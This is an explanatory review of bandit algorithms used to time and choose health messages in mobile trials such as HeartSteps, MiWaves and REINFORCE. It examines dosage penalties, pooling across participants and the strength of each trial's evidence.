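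$$X_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.95\,X_t + 1 & \text{if the app sent a prompt} \\ 0.95\,X_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weight of a prompt halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 decision times (2.7 days). If the app sent a prompt every time, the dosage would approach its upper limit of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. A constant sending probability of 0.1 leads to an average dosage of 2, and a probability of 0.8 leads to 16.

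Anti-sedentary messages, which the algorithm does not control, also raise the dosage. If one goes out between two decision times, dosage rises by 1, and it still rises by only 1 if the person also received a walking suggestion in that interval. With 1.5 anti-sedentary messages a day, never more than one per interval, dosage would settle at about 6 even if the app sent no walking suggestions.

To turn dosage into a price, the algorithm uses a simple look-ahead model. The model treats location, weather and the other features as if they were drawn afresh at each decision time, so that a suggestion cannot influence them. Only dosage carries over from one decision to the next. Everything the future holds then depends on a single number between 0 and 20, and the algorithm can calculate a value *V*(*x*), the discounted total of later rewards that it expects from a dosage of *x*. Leaving aside the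 anti-sedentary messages, the threshold is the difference that one more prompt makes to this value:

$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,\big[V(0.95x) - V(0.95x + 1)\big]$$

As before, γ is the discount rate. In this model, a higher dosage can reduce later rewards by lowering ordinary walking or by making the next suggestions less effective. Because of the second effect, the threshold can differ between someone who has had few prompts in the past week and someone who has just received ten.

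A simplified example uses only the first route. Suppose each unit of dosage takes 2 steps off every later half-hour and γ is 0.9. A suggestion now adds one unit of dosage at the next decision time, for a discounted loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 steps. At each decision time after that, the discounted loss is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 times the previous one. The total loss is 1.8/(1 − 0.855), or about 12 steps, so a suggestion that adds fewer steps than that is not worth sending.

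The threshold matters most when a benefit is small but well established. If the algorithm's distribution for the effect has a mean of 10 steps and a standard deviation of 5, an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit has *p* at 0.98, and the app sends at the upper limit of 0.8. With a threshold of 12.4 steps, *p* falls to 0.32. The threshold also helps when suggestions have no effect on a person. As the data accumulate, an estimate near zero becomes clearly distinguishable from 12.4, and the sending probability falls towards the lower limit.

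The size of the penalty on each prompt is partly a design choice. With γ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same harm of 2 steps per unit of dosage gives a threshold of 33 steps. The harm is also uncertain, because the V1 data on dosage came from comparisons that the trial had not randomised. The algorithm counts burden only when it lowers step counts, so the threshold does not rise if a person finds the app irritating but walks as much as before.

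### Models that let each person habituate and recover differently

Dosage has the same rate of decay for everyone. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) models the process itself, using what it calls ROGUE bandits, short for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each action *a* has a state *x* that determines how well it currently works. The state changes with use:

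$$x_{a,t+1} = \text{proj}\,\big(A_a x_{a,t} + B_a \pi_{a,t} + K_a\big)$$

In this equation, π is 1 if the algorithm chooses the action and 0 if it does not. *B* describes how choosing the action once changes the state, *A* describes how much of the state persists, and *K* describes where the state drifts when the algorithm does not choose the action. The projection "proj" keeps the state within bounds. An action that people tire of becomes less effective each time the algorithm chooses it and regains some of its effect when it is not chosen.

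The HeartSteps dosage formula has the same form, with *A* fixed at 0.95, *B* at 1 and *K* at 0. HeartSteps then learns how strongly the count changes a person's walking and response to prompts, but not how quickly the count should fade. That rate could differ a great deal between people. If 80% of one person's state persisted from one decision time to the next, the influence of a prompt would halve in about three decision times, less than a day. If 99% of another person's state persisted, halving would take two weeks, and the fixed decay of 5% per decision time would fit neither of them.

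In a ROGUE bandit, no single action is always best, because the best choice depends on what the algorithm did before. Regret is therefore measured against an oracle that makes the best choice at every step, given the changing states. This flexibility means the algorithm has to estimate from the rewards both how each person habituates and how useful each action is, which is difficult with only five noisy half-hour step counts per person per day. HeartSteps V2 instead uses an assumed decay rate, which will be wrong for some people.

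*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* adds clipping to a version of ROGUE that uses Thompson sampling. Clipping keeps the data suitable for the analyses used in micro-randomised trials.

### The simulation and the first eight people

In the simulation based on HeartSteps V1, the V2 algorithm earned no more reward than a standard Thompson sampling bandit for eight of the 37 simulated participants. Some people may respond well to frequent prompts. For them, a threshold initially based on the average participant in an earlier trial withholds useful suggestions until the algorithm adjusts it using their own data.

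Liao and colleagues also piloted the algorithm on eight people. They compared walking before and after the algorithm took control of the suggestions, but without a control group they couldn't isolate the algorithm's effect. Better weather or growing familiarity with the app would produce the same kind of change. Individual participants' records are more informative because they show how the probability of sending a suggestion changed with its estimated effect.

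For participant 4, the estimated effect of a suggestion fell below zero, and the sending probability then stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. If the person was always available, that meant one or two suggestions a day despite the negative estimate. These prompts came from Thompson sampling, because the estimate was uncertain enough to leave a fair chance that the effect was positive. The probability stayed well above its lower limit of 0.1, so lowering or removing the limit would have changed nothing for this person. Sending fewer prompts would have required a higher threshold, a faster reduction in uncertainty, or a rule that made sending less likely when the effect was uncertain.

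Participant 7 began responding less well, and the sending probability fell about six days later. Six days contain 30 decision times, enough for up to 24 suggestions at the upper limit. An algorithm that gives all its past data equal weight reacts late, and later still if the change comes near the end of the trial. If someone responded well for 20 days and then stopped responding, a plain average would still be at 77% of its old value six days later. After 60 good days, it would still be at 91%. Discarding old data would speed up the reaction, but the estimates would then rest on even fewer observations.

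### What the team changed for the later trial

The paper appeared in a journal in March 2020, under the same title, as Liao and colleagues prepared for a larger trial. Ghosh and colleagues describe the algorithm as it ran on 91 later users, and it differs from the 2019 design. The team updated the starting distributions for the coefficients. It also raised the lower limit from 0.1 to 0.2 and changed how the app turns *p* into a sending probability:

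$$h(p) = \min\{0.8,\; 0.2 + 1.6 \cdot \max(p - 0.5,\, 0)\}$$

Under this rule, the probability of sending a prompt stays at 0.2 until *p*, the estimated probability that the effect exceeds the threshold, passes 0.5. It then rises linearly, reaching 0.8 when *p* is 0.875. The table compares this rule with plain limits of 0.1 and 0.8.

| *p* | Sending probability with plain limits | Sending probability under the later rule |
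|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the algorithm's estimates leave it unclear whether a suggestion would help, it now sends one a day instead of two or three. Participant 4's probability of receiving a suggestion would have stayed at 0.2 for as long as the estimated effect was negative, assuming a threshold of zero or more. But people who clearly do not benefit now receive twice as many suggestions as before. The largest importance weight falls from 10 to 5, which makes the later analysis more stable.

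For these users, the app also sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 during the first week. The algorithm learned from their responses that week, so by the time it began to influence the suggestions, it had some data on each person as well as the V1 results. Under the new limits, and counting that first week, a user who was always available would be expected to receive between about 92 and 341 suggestions over 90 days.

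Partway through the trial, the team changed the rule for setting the sending probability for a small number of users. Analysts who rerun the algorithm on the trial's data therefore have to choose between the rules actually used for those users and the rule the team intended. Ghosh and colleagues used the intended rule for everyone.

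## Did HeartSteps adapt to individuals? Re-examining data from 91 users

For each HeartSteps participant, researchers can plot how the algorithm's estimate of a suggestion's benefit changed from day to day. Ghosh and colleagues show two striking plots from the 91 people who used the later version of the HeartSteps V2 algorithm. One person's estimate rose above zero within a few days and stayed there in every situation. Another's was mostly positive when their step count in that time slot had been steady over the past week, and mostly negative when it had varied. Both plots suggest that the algorithm learned what suited each person, but it can also produce similar plots for people on whom suggestions have no effect.

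The plotted number, the *forecast*, is above zero when the estimated probability that a suggestion is worth sending exceeds 0.5.

### How chance can look like learning

The algorithm never discards old data, so chance results from the first days keep affecting its estimate. Suppose suggestions have no effect on someone, but in the first week that person happens to average 40 more steps in half-hours with a suggestion than in those without. The difference would have to be below −40 steps in the second week for the two-week average to fall below zero.

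Chance variation in the early data can also slow the algorithm's learning. If it pushes the first forecasts of a suggestion's effect below zero, the app sends suggestions with a probability of 0.2, the lower limit. The app then collects about a third less information per decision time than it would at 0.5, so the algorithm takes longer to correct its forecasts.

Luck alone can often create a consistent plot. In a simplified case, each day of a 90-day trial yields one independent estimate of the effect, equally likely to fall above or below zero, and the plot shows the running average. The least likely result is for the average to spend half the trial above zero and half below. The chance that it is on the same side of zero for at least 90% of the days is about 43%.

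### The resampling test

Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked how often their algorithm would produce such plots if the apparent pattern did not exist. Their test has four steps:

1. They express the pattern as a score. For a consistently positive or negative forecast, the score is the share of days on which the average forecast is above zero. For a state feature such as location, it is the share of days on which the forecast is higher when the feature is 1 than when it is 0. They call a user "interesting" if the score is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.
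2. They build a simulated copy of each user without the pattern. To do this, they fit the reward model to the person's whole record and then set the effect of suggestions to zero. When they test a feature, they remove only that feature's influence on the effect.
3. They rerun the algorithm 500 times on each copy. Every run makes new random draws, so the copy receives different suggestions and the algorithm arrives at different estimates.
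4. They count the interesting users in each of the 500 simulated trials and compare these counts with the real one.

The copies closely resemble the real people. Location, weather and availability remain as the app recorded them, and only dosage changes, because it depends on the suggestions sent. The part of each half-hour's walking that the fitted model could not explain is added back to the same half-hour, so a week with little walking in the real record also has little walking in the copy.

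Suppose nine of the 20 users in a simplified trial look interesting. In simulated trials without any effect, each user has a 43% chance of looking interesting, and about half of these trials produce nine or more such users. A count of nine is therefore unremarkable. If 15 of the 20 looked interesting, only about two of 500 simulated trials would produce that many, and chance would be a poor explanation.

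The same comparison works for one person. If someone's real score is 1.0 and 100 of their 500 copies have scores just as extreme, their plot is weak evidence that the algorithm adapted to them. If none do, the algorithm probably responded to something real.

### What survived the test

After a first week of suggestions at a fixed probability, the learning algorithm set the probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Many records were too sparse to score. A day counted towards the consistency score only if the person was available at two or more decision times. To score a feature, the analysis needed each of its two values to occur at least twice within three days. This left 63 of the 91 users for the analysis of overall consistency and only 12 for the analysis of location.

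| Pattern in the forecasts | Users analysed | Interesting users | Simulated trials without the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always on one side of zero | 63 | 18 | About 20% had a more extreme count |
| Almost always above zero | 63 | 17 | None had as many as 17 |
| Almost always below zero | 63 | 1 | All had more than 1 |
| Differs by variation | 60 | 39 | None had as many as 39 |
| Differs by location | 12 | 7 | None had as many as 7 |
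| Differs by engagement | 43 | 4 | Nearly all had at least 4 |

The real and simulated trials differ in the direction of the consistent users' forecasts, although the first row alone would suggest that chance explains the consistent plots. In the real trial, 17 of the 18 consistent users had forecasts above zero, more than in any simulated trial. Every simulated trial had more users with forecasts almost always below zero than the real trial did, probably because the sending threshold is usually positive.

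Of the 18 people, 13 had scores that their own copies almost never matched. The plots for the other five could easily be due to chance. The person whose forecast stayed above zero had a score that none of their 500 copies reached.

Variation produced the clearest result of any feature. For most of the 39 interesting users, the algorithm estimated that suggestions helped more when the person's steps in that time slot had been steady. The person in the second plot had a score of 0, as did only one of their 500 copies.

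For location, the forecasts mostly favoured suggestions at home or at work, which agrees with the exploratory finding from HeartSteps V1. The team had set the expected influence of location to zero, so the algorithm did not start out favouring these places. But seven of 12 people is a small basis, and those who moved between places often enough to be included in the analysis may differ from the rest.

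The re-examination did not support the idea that HeartSteps adapted to individuals based on their engagement. The design team had chosen engagement as a feature because they expected it to affect how well suggestions worked. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the team reconsider how they define it.

The researchers also varied the cut-offs for an interesting score and for sufficient data. The results for consistently positive forecasts and for all three features held, but the combined count in the first row changed a lot.

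### Whether people needed different policies

Ghosh and colleagues say an algorithm personalises when it learns which action is better in a given state and keeps choosing that action more often. The results are encouraging under that definition, but they do not show that people differed from one another.

The simulated trials for consistent forecasts assume that suggestions have no effect on anyone. The real trial would therefore contain more consistently positive users than these simulations even if suggestions helped everybody equally. In the results for variation, most people's forecasts differed in the same direction, so a single rule of sending more suggestions in steady time slots might have served nearly all of them. A test for individual differences would have to simulate people who share the group's average response and check whether the real forecasts vary more than the simulated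 ones.

The test also relies on the algorithm's own reward model, which assumes that a suggestion's effect depends on the state in a simple way and does not otherwise change over time. The steep decline in HeartSteps V1 casts doubt on that assumption. The simulations also keep the same 91 people, so they account for chance in the algorithm's random choices but not in who was recruited, and another 91 people might show different patterns.

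Learning which half-hours bring more steps also does not show that the algorithm improved health. The resampling analysis examines the algorithm's forecasts and includes no clinical outcomes, such as blood pressure. All 91 users received the learning algorithm after their first week, so the trial had no group whose suggestions continued at a fixed probability. Comparing the first week with later weeks would not make up for this, because users' responses to suggestions may fade whatever the algorithm does.

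The recorded sending probabilities could help analysts estimate how many steps people would have taken in the next half-hour under a different rule, but they are much less useful for estimating the effect of using that rule for three months. To find out whether learning helped, a team would have to randomise people between a learning and a non-learning version.

### Letting the data decide how much to pool

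An algorithm that learns about each person separately wastes information if people mostly respond alike, but a common policy will be wrong for many of them if they differ widely. In *IntelligentPooling*, Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) propose an algorithm that estimates during the trial how much people differ and pools their data accordingly.

Their model splits each person's coefficients into two parts:

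$$w_i = w_{\text{pop}} + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_u)$$

The vector *w*ₚₒₚ describes the average participant, and the *random effect* *u*ᵢ describes how person *i* departs from that average. The variance of *u*ᵢ, Σᵤ, determines how strongly the algorithm pools data across people. Everyone has practically the same policy when the variance is close to zero, while each person's policy depends almost entirely on their own data when it is very large.

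The example from the first section shows what happens in between. After eleven days, one person's half-hours with a suggestion came out 70 steps lower, with a standard error of 58. Suppose that the average participant gains 20 steps and that the algorithm already knows this average precisely. The estimate for this person is then

$$20 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + 58^2}\,(-70 - 20)$$

where σᵤ is the standard deviation of the true effect across people.

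| Standard deviation across people | Weight on the person's own data | Estimated effect in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 17 |
| 40 | 32% | −9 |
| 100 | 75% | −47 |

In the original example, the team chose the figure of 40 before the trial. IntelligentPooling instead uses *empirical Bayes* to choose the variance that makes the rewards observed so far most probable. Roughly, it compares the differences between people with those that noise alone would create. If the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 80 steps, and noise alone would produce one of 58, the true effects have a standard deviation of about √(80² − 58²), or 55 steps. If the estimates have a standard deviation of only 58 steps, there is no evidence that people differ, and the algorithm pools almost completely.

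Estimating the variance repeatedly can require a lot of computing. In *Fast Physical Activity Suggestions*, Menictas, Tomkins and Murphy (2020) developed a faster method for a related model that also lets responses change over time in the trial. In a simulated trial with 32 users, their method took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while standard software took 757 seconds on the same kind.

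### Pooling in simulation

Tomkins and colleagues tested IntelligentPooling on simulated trials built from HeartSteps V1 data, each with 32 users who took part for ten weeks. The algorithm chose between walking suggestions and anti-sedentary messages. In one setting, the users belonged to two hidden groups. A walking suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other.

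The comparison included a single policy for everyone, a separate algorithm for each person, and Gang of Bandits, which pools data across similar users based on a network that the researchers supply in advance. The table shows how often each method sent walking suggestions.

| Method | Group that usually benefits | Group that usually doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 49% | 46% | 3 points |
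| Separate algorithms | 65% | 49% | 16 points |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% | 22 points |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% | 23 points |

The single policy barely distinguished between the groups. Separate algorithms did, but they learned slowly and sent walking suggestions to the wrong group about half the time. IntelligentPooling separated the groups about as well as Gang of Bandits, without being given information about which users were similar. Tomkins and colleagues report that IntelligentPooling had 26% lower regret than the state-of-the-art approach.

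When all simulated people responded the same way, the single policy did very well, as one would expect. In another setting, individual effects came from a normal distribution, as IntelligentPooling assumes. Real people's differences may not fit that assumption, so these simulations probably overstate how well the method works.

Tomkins and colleagues also simulated a decline in responsiveness, with prompts becoming harmful from the seventh week. They added a random effect for time in the trial, so the algorithm could apply what it learned from earlier participants' later weeks to people who joined afterwards. In their tenth week, the first participants to enrol still received prompts at 30% of decision times, while the last group received them at 6%. With a separate algorithm for each participant, the figures were 76% and 59%. Pooling data across participants reduced over-prompting for everyone,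 but the early participants received most of the unwanted prompts that the algorithm learned from.

### Ten people in a live trial

The live study of IntelligentPooling added ten people to the HeartSteps V2 trial in Seattle. The algorithm also learned from the ten participants who enrolled before them, and had 107 usable observations when the first of the new group joined. Because there were so few people, the team used a simple model that let individuals differ in their average walking and their average response to suggestions, but not in how location or other features changed that response.

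The algorithm could use only about 23% of decision times, or roughly 104 of the planned 450 per person. The app could not send a suggestion if the person was active or had recently been very active, if they had just received another notification, or if the watch had not contacted the server in the previous ten minutes. In HeartSteps V1, participants were available about 80% of the time.

Low availability changes the earlier calculations about burden and learning. At 23% availability, even the highest sending probability of 0.8 would produce less than one suggestion a day. These participants received an average of 0.2 a day, or about 18 over the trial. Low availability also doubles the standard error of one person's effect. With the invented standard deviation of 200 steps per half-hour, it would be about 39 steps after 90 days instead of 19, even if the app had sent suggestions half the times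 this person was available.

The average logarithm of the step count was 4.47 after a suggestion and 3.65 at decision times without one, which corresponds to more than twice as many steps. But this is a raw comparison, and some or all of the difference may be due to when the algorithm made suggestions more likely.

The final estimates suggest some personalisation, since the estimated effect was above zero for some participants and below zero for others. For one participant, User A, there was little evidence of a benefit, and a single policy for everyone might have sent too many suggestions. Tomkins and colleagues also reran the learning step with a separate model for each person, and those estimates hardly moved from their starting values. IntelligentPooling's estimates moved faster, but the true effects are unknown, so nobody can tell whether they moved in the right direction. The team presents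 the study as evidence that the method can run in a live trial and does not claim that it improves health.

### MiWaves: a pooled algorithm for reducing cannabis use

MiWaves is an app for people aged 18 to 25 who use cannabis regularly and want to cut down. *reBandit* (2024) introduced the app's algorithm, a bandit that also uses random effects to share data between participants. In *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), Ghosh, Guo and colleagues describe the version that ran in a live trial from March to May 2024.

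The trial enrolled 122 people for 30 days each. Twice a day, the app asked participants about their cannabis use, sleep and other habits. After each check-in, or when the time to complete it ran out, the algorithm decided whether to send a supportive message. It used three facts: whether it was morning or evening, whether the person had recently engaged with the app, and whether they had reported using cannabis at the latest check-in. The algorithm updated its estimates every night and the variance that controls pooling once a week.

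The reward measured engagement on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: the person neither completed the check-in nor used the app
- 1: they browsed the app for more than ten seconds but skipped the check-in
- 2: they completed the check-in
- 3: they completed it and also reported thinking about or using an idea from a message

The reward does not include cannabis use because the team assumed that people who engage more with the app will use less cannabis. If that assumption were wrong, the algorithm could still increase the reward without reducing cannabis use.

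The sending probability followed a smooth curve between 0.2 and 0.8, which implies between 12 and 48 messages per person on average. If the data showed with certainty that a message had no effect, the probability of sending it would be 0.3. For a certain gain of 0.1 points, it would be about 0.57. Because the curve is smooth, small differences in the data don't cause large jumps in the probability, which makes the pooled data easier to analyse afterwards.

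To prepare the algorithm, the team simulated participants using an earlier study of substance use in the same age group, in which 42 of the 70 participants had enough data. In two of the three simulated settings for effect size, the team adjusted the model on the assumption that messages never do harm, so those settings could not show how the algorithm would treat people whom messages put off.

*It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports how participants experienced the trial. People engaged with 77% of check-ins. Of the 112 who completed the final survey, 73% said no message had come at an inconvenient time, and on average people rated the number of messages as about right. Others described messages arriving during work, meetings or classes. The algorithm had no information about people's schedules, so it could not learn to avoid these moments. It also did not choose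 the content of the messages, which the app picked at random. One participant said some of them caused guilt.

The survey paper does not report whether cannabis use fell. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that the trial had only one arm, so a fall in use would not show that the app, let alone its learning algorithm, had caused it. Thirty-four participants volunteered that MiWaves had made them more aware of their habits. They mostly credited the check-ins and the graphs of their own data, both of which everyone could access whatever the algorithm decided.

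## Text messages for people with diabetes: a 2017 walking trial and REINFORCE

Two trials for people with type 2 diabetes had separate control groups, unlike the HeartSteps trials. Their algorithms mainly chose the content of a daily text message rather than its timing.

### What a 2014 simulation predicted

Piette, Farris and colleagues (2014), in *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support*, made the case for learning which message suits which patient before anyone had live evidence for it in medication support. Their 60 simulated patients missed doses for up to three reasons: doubts about how serious their disease was, worries about the medicine, and forgetfulness. The chance that a patient took the medicine on a given day was

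$$P(\text{adherence}) = \alpha_{\text{disease}} \times \alpha_{\text{medicine}} \times \alpha_{\text{remember}}$$

Each α is 1 if the patient does not have that barrier and averages 0.65 if they do. Forty patients had one barrier and took their medicine on about 65% of days. The other 20 had two barriers and took it on about 42% of days, for an overall average of 57%. A message that addressed one of the patient's barriers raised that barrier's α from 0.65 to about 0.90 for that day. Any other message had no effect.

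The algorithm, an upper confidence bound method called LinUCB, observed whether each patient took the medicine after each type of message. The simulation compared it with three simpler methods. The table shows adherence after 180 days.

| Scenario | Learning algorithm | Tailored to a baseline survey | Random messages | Reminders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of patients misreport their barrier | 78% | 73% | 67% | 66% |
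| A third of patients change barrier halfway through | 78% | 73% | 68% | 66% |
| Patients tire of frequent messages | 70% | 57% | 57% | 56% |

In the second scenario, survey-based tailoring was ahead for the first 90 days because the survey answers were correct. The learning algorithm overtook it around day 100, after some patients' barriers had changed.

In the third scenario, a message caused fatigue if the patient had also received messages on the previous two days. Each day of fatigue reduced the effect of a well-matched message by 5%, and each day without fatigue restored 10%. The algorithm could also send nothing, and it settled on sending messages for two days and then skipping a day. The other methods kept sending messages every day until the messages had no effect.

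The simulation's assumptions made that success likely. The algorithm's state recorded whether a message had gone out on each of the previous two days, the same information the fatigue rule used. None of the simpler methods had rest days, although a tailored schedule that skipped every third day would also have prevented fatigue. No simulated message made a patient less likely to take the medicine. Piette and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions, such as how common each barrier was, were fairly arbitrary.

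### The walking trial

Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017), in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, tested a learning algorithm on 27 sedentary patients of a hospital clinic in Israel. Each patient agreed a personal activity plan with a physician, with an average target of 139 minutes a week. Over a planned 26 weeks, a phone app recorded their walks, counting only those of ten minutes or more. Seven people in the control arm received the same reminder to exercise once a week. The 20 in the treatment arm received weekly summaries and, each day, one of four options:

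- a *negative* message, which told the person that they needed to exercise to reach their goals
- a *positive-self* message, which gave the percentage of the weekly goal achieved so far and praised the person for keeping to the plan
- a *positive-social* message, which gave the same percentage and told the person that they were exercising more than the average member of their group
- no message

The messages were not always true. The groups in the positive-social message did not exist, and someone who had already reached the weekly goal could still get the negative message. The team did not restrict who could get which message, so that the algorithm could learn freely. Because the reward measured walking, not accuracy, the algorithm could favour a false message if people walked more after it. Activity increased most after the positive-social message.

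For the first three months, a predetermined policy chose the messages partly at random and sent nothing on 20% of days. After that, a contextual bandit chose them, refitting a single linear regression every day to all the data collected so far. The features were the person's recent activity, progress towards the weekly goal, age, gender, and the number of days since they had last received each message.

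The reward was the next day's minutes of activity divided by the current day's. This ratio can favor uneven activity over steady activity. Someone who walks 40 minutes every day has a constant reward of 1, while someone who alternates between 20 and 60 minutes walks just as much but gets rewards of 3 and 1/3, an average of 1.67. The ratio is also undefined after a day without a counted walk, and the paper does not explain how the team treated such days.

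The algorithm explored with softmax. The team used data from the first months to set the temperature so that each of the four options had a probability above 10%, and therefore below 70%, and did not adjust it afterwards. Unlike the fixed limits in HeartSteps V2, this setting could not guarantee the 10% minimum if later predictions moved further apart.

The paper gives the temperature as 5 but does not give the formula. Under the usual formula, a message predicted to double someone's walking would be only 22% more likely to be sent than one predicted to leave it unchanged. If the team used that formula, the learned policy probably chose messages almost at random.

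### Walking, blood sugar and satisfaction

Yom-Tov and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's activity over time and averaged the slopes. The table gives the average daily change, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Measure | Learned messages | Initial policy | Weekly reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of walking | +0.012 (0.002) | −0.001 (0.008) | −0.004 (0.002) |
| Walking pace | +0.002 (0.005) | −0.009 (0.005) | −0.010 (0.007) |

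The published table gives walking in minutes, which would mean the learned messages were associated with about one extra minute of walking a day after three months. But the text describes activity as a fraction of each person's target, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The learned messages outperformed the weekly reminder by much more than the standard errors would explain. But the control arm had only seven people, and the averages gave more weight to people whose activity closely followed a straight line. The difference between the learned and initial policies is less clear, because its 95% interval includes zero (about −0.003 to 0.029, if the two periods are treated as independent).

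The evidence on pace is even weaker. The paper describes the increase under the personalised messages as significant, but the estimated increase is less than half its standard error.

Blood sugar improved slightly across the whole trial. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the preceding months, fell by an average of 0.28 percentage points (standard deviation 0.84). People with personalised messages had larger reductions in a regression that also included starting HbA1c and the activity target, but the paper gives no size or interval for this effect. The control arm started at 8.7%, a percentage point higher than the treatment arm, and doctors were free to change anyone's drugs or diet during the trial. The team says larger groups are needed to confirm the result.

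In the satisfaction survey, 80% of respondents in the treatment arm said the messages had helped them exercise more often, compared with none in the control arm (p = .01). But 56% of the treatment arm and 67% of the control arm said they had become more active. The control percentages could come from three or six respondents, but not from all seven people in that arm.

### REINFORCE: texts about taking medicine

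Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, used the approach to encourage people to take their pills. Their trial, REINFORCE, enrolled 60 people with type 2 diabetes at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Massachusetts. All took one to three oral diabetes drugs and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5%, above the usual treatment target. For six months, everyone used electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened. Twenty-nine people received daily texts chosen by the algorithm. The other 31 received only an introductory text and, if needed, reminders to reconnect their pill bottles.

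The algorithm ran on Microsoft Personalizer, a commercial contextual bandit system. It chose among five features of a message, which the team called behavioural factors:

- framing, which could be neutral, positive (the benefits of taking the medicine) or negative (the consequences of not taking it)
- history, the number of days in the past week on which the person had taken the medicine
- social reinforcement, such as a mention of loved ones
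- content, either a reminder or information
- reflection, such as a question for the person to think about

The team wrote 128 texts covering 47 combinations of these factors. After the algorithm chose a combination, the system picked a matching text at random. The reward was the fraction of the day's doses that the person took, as recorded by the pill bottles. This reward is much closer to the trial's goal than app engagement was in MiWaves. The algorithm also used personal characteristics, the days since each factor had last appeared, and whether the person had already taken that day's medicine.

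Average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without them. The standard deviations were 30.8 and 29.4 points, which implies an interval of roughly −9 to 22 points for the raw 6.6-point difference. After adjustment for baseline characteristics, the difference was 13.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 27.1, p = .047).

The arms differed in education, marital status and number of drugs, and adjusting for such differences can make a small trial more precise. But here the adjustment doubled the estimate, and the team had originally planned it only for a secondary analysis. The sample size calculation assumed a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but the actual figure was about 30. With that much variation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 22 points. In such a small trial, an estimate that just reaches statistical significance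 is likely to be too high.

The benefit appeared larger in people with an HbA1c below 9%, but this was an exploratory subgroup analysis. The paper gives the effect in this group as 36.6 points in the abstract and 33.6 in the results. It does not report whether blood sugar fell.

### What the algorithm sent and to whom

Early in REINFORCE, the algorithm favoured negative framing, but positive framing became more common after about two months. Social reinforcement, informational or reminder content, and reflective questions also reached more people as the trial went on, while the share receiving their medication history stayed about the same. The algorithm's predictions depended most on baseline HbA1c, how actively people managed their own health, the number of drugs they took, insulin use and employment.

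Lauffenburger and colleagues treat the model's growing ability to explain daily adherence as a sign that it had learned to send better messages. By the end of the trial, its five factors explained over 40% of the variation. But messages can predict adherence without affecting it, because an algorithm that chooses them partly by personal characteristics will send different messages to people who were already more or less adherent. The walking trial's model explained a similar 43%, and its reward is even easier to predict, since a day with very little walking is usually followed by one with more.

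Comparisons between the factors have the same problem. Adherence was 91% on days with a history message and about 76% on days with positive framing, social reinforcement or a reflective question. It was also about 90% on the day after a history message. The message may have had a lasting effect, or the algorithm may have sent history messages mainly to people who reliably took their medicine. Most texts also combined four or five factors, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish.

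Both teams used *k*-means clustering to group people by how they seemed to respond to different messages. In REINFORCE, nine people adhered best with history messages and four with history or social messages. The remaining 16 did equally well with every type, so choosing among types offered them no obvious benefit. In the walking trial, a mostly male group of five became more active after messages, while a group of four became less active after any message.

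These groups are weak evidence that people needed different messages, because *k*-means always produces as many groups as the analyst requests. A resampling test like the one Ghosh and colleagues applied to HeartSteps could show whether chance would produce similar groups. The walking trial's numbers are also inconsistent. According to the text, the clustering covered 22 treated users, but the treatment arm had 20 people and the three groups add up to 18.

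### The order of messages

In the walking trial, the change in activity after a message depended on which message the person had received the day before (interaction p = .02). Negative and positive-self messages were each followed by less activity on average, but activity increased when a positive-self message came the day after a negative one. Gains were smaller when people received the positive-social message day after day.

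The algorithm could take the order of messages into account because its inputs included how long ago each message had been sent. But it was a bandit, so it could not choose a discouraging message today to make tomorrow's praise more effective.

This finding does not show that one order works better than another, because the algorithm chose the pairs partly based on recent activity. If it tended to send the positive-self message after days with little walking, the pair would appear to work because activity would usually recover the next day anyway. To settle the question, a trial would have to randomise whole sequences, or analysts would have to use the recorded probabilities to correct for the algorithm's choices.

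In REINFORCE, by contrast, adherence was highest when people received messages with negative framing or their medication history two days in a row. Repetition may work better for encouraging people to take pills than to walk, but the algorithm may also have kept sending these messages to people with high adherence.

### Silence, exploration and reports of harm

Neither algorithm could write its own messages, but both had fewer protections against burden than HeartSteps V2.

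| Question | Walking trial | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Could the algorithm send nothing? | Yes, as one of four daily options | Yes, by design, but people received about 177 texts each in six months |
| What governed exploration? | Softmax, set so that every option initially had a probability above 10% | Softmax, with 10% of daily choices made at random |
| What happened when data were missing? | No message if the phone had sent no data for 12 hours | A reward of zero if no adherence data arrived within two days |
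| How many people stopped? | Activity data lasted 20 weeks on average, with no significant difference between arms | One person with texts and three without did not complete follow-up |

In the walking trial, the 10% minimum limited how often the algorithm could send nothing, as well as how often it could send a message. If the minimum held, even someone who became less active after every message would receive one on at least 30% of days. REINFORCE sent nearly one text a day. Each person received an average of 28 different texts, so a typical text was sent about six times. Neither trial tested the 2014 simulation's prediction that the algorithm could detect fatigue and send fewer messages.

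REINFORCE assigned a reward of zero when data were missing, which could also distort what the algorithm learned. If a pill bottle stayed disconnected, that day's message could count as a failure even though the person had taken every dose.

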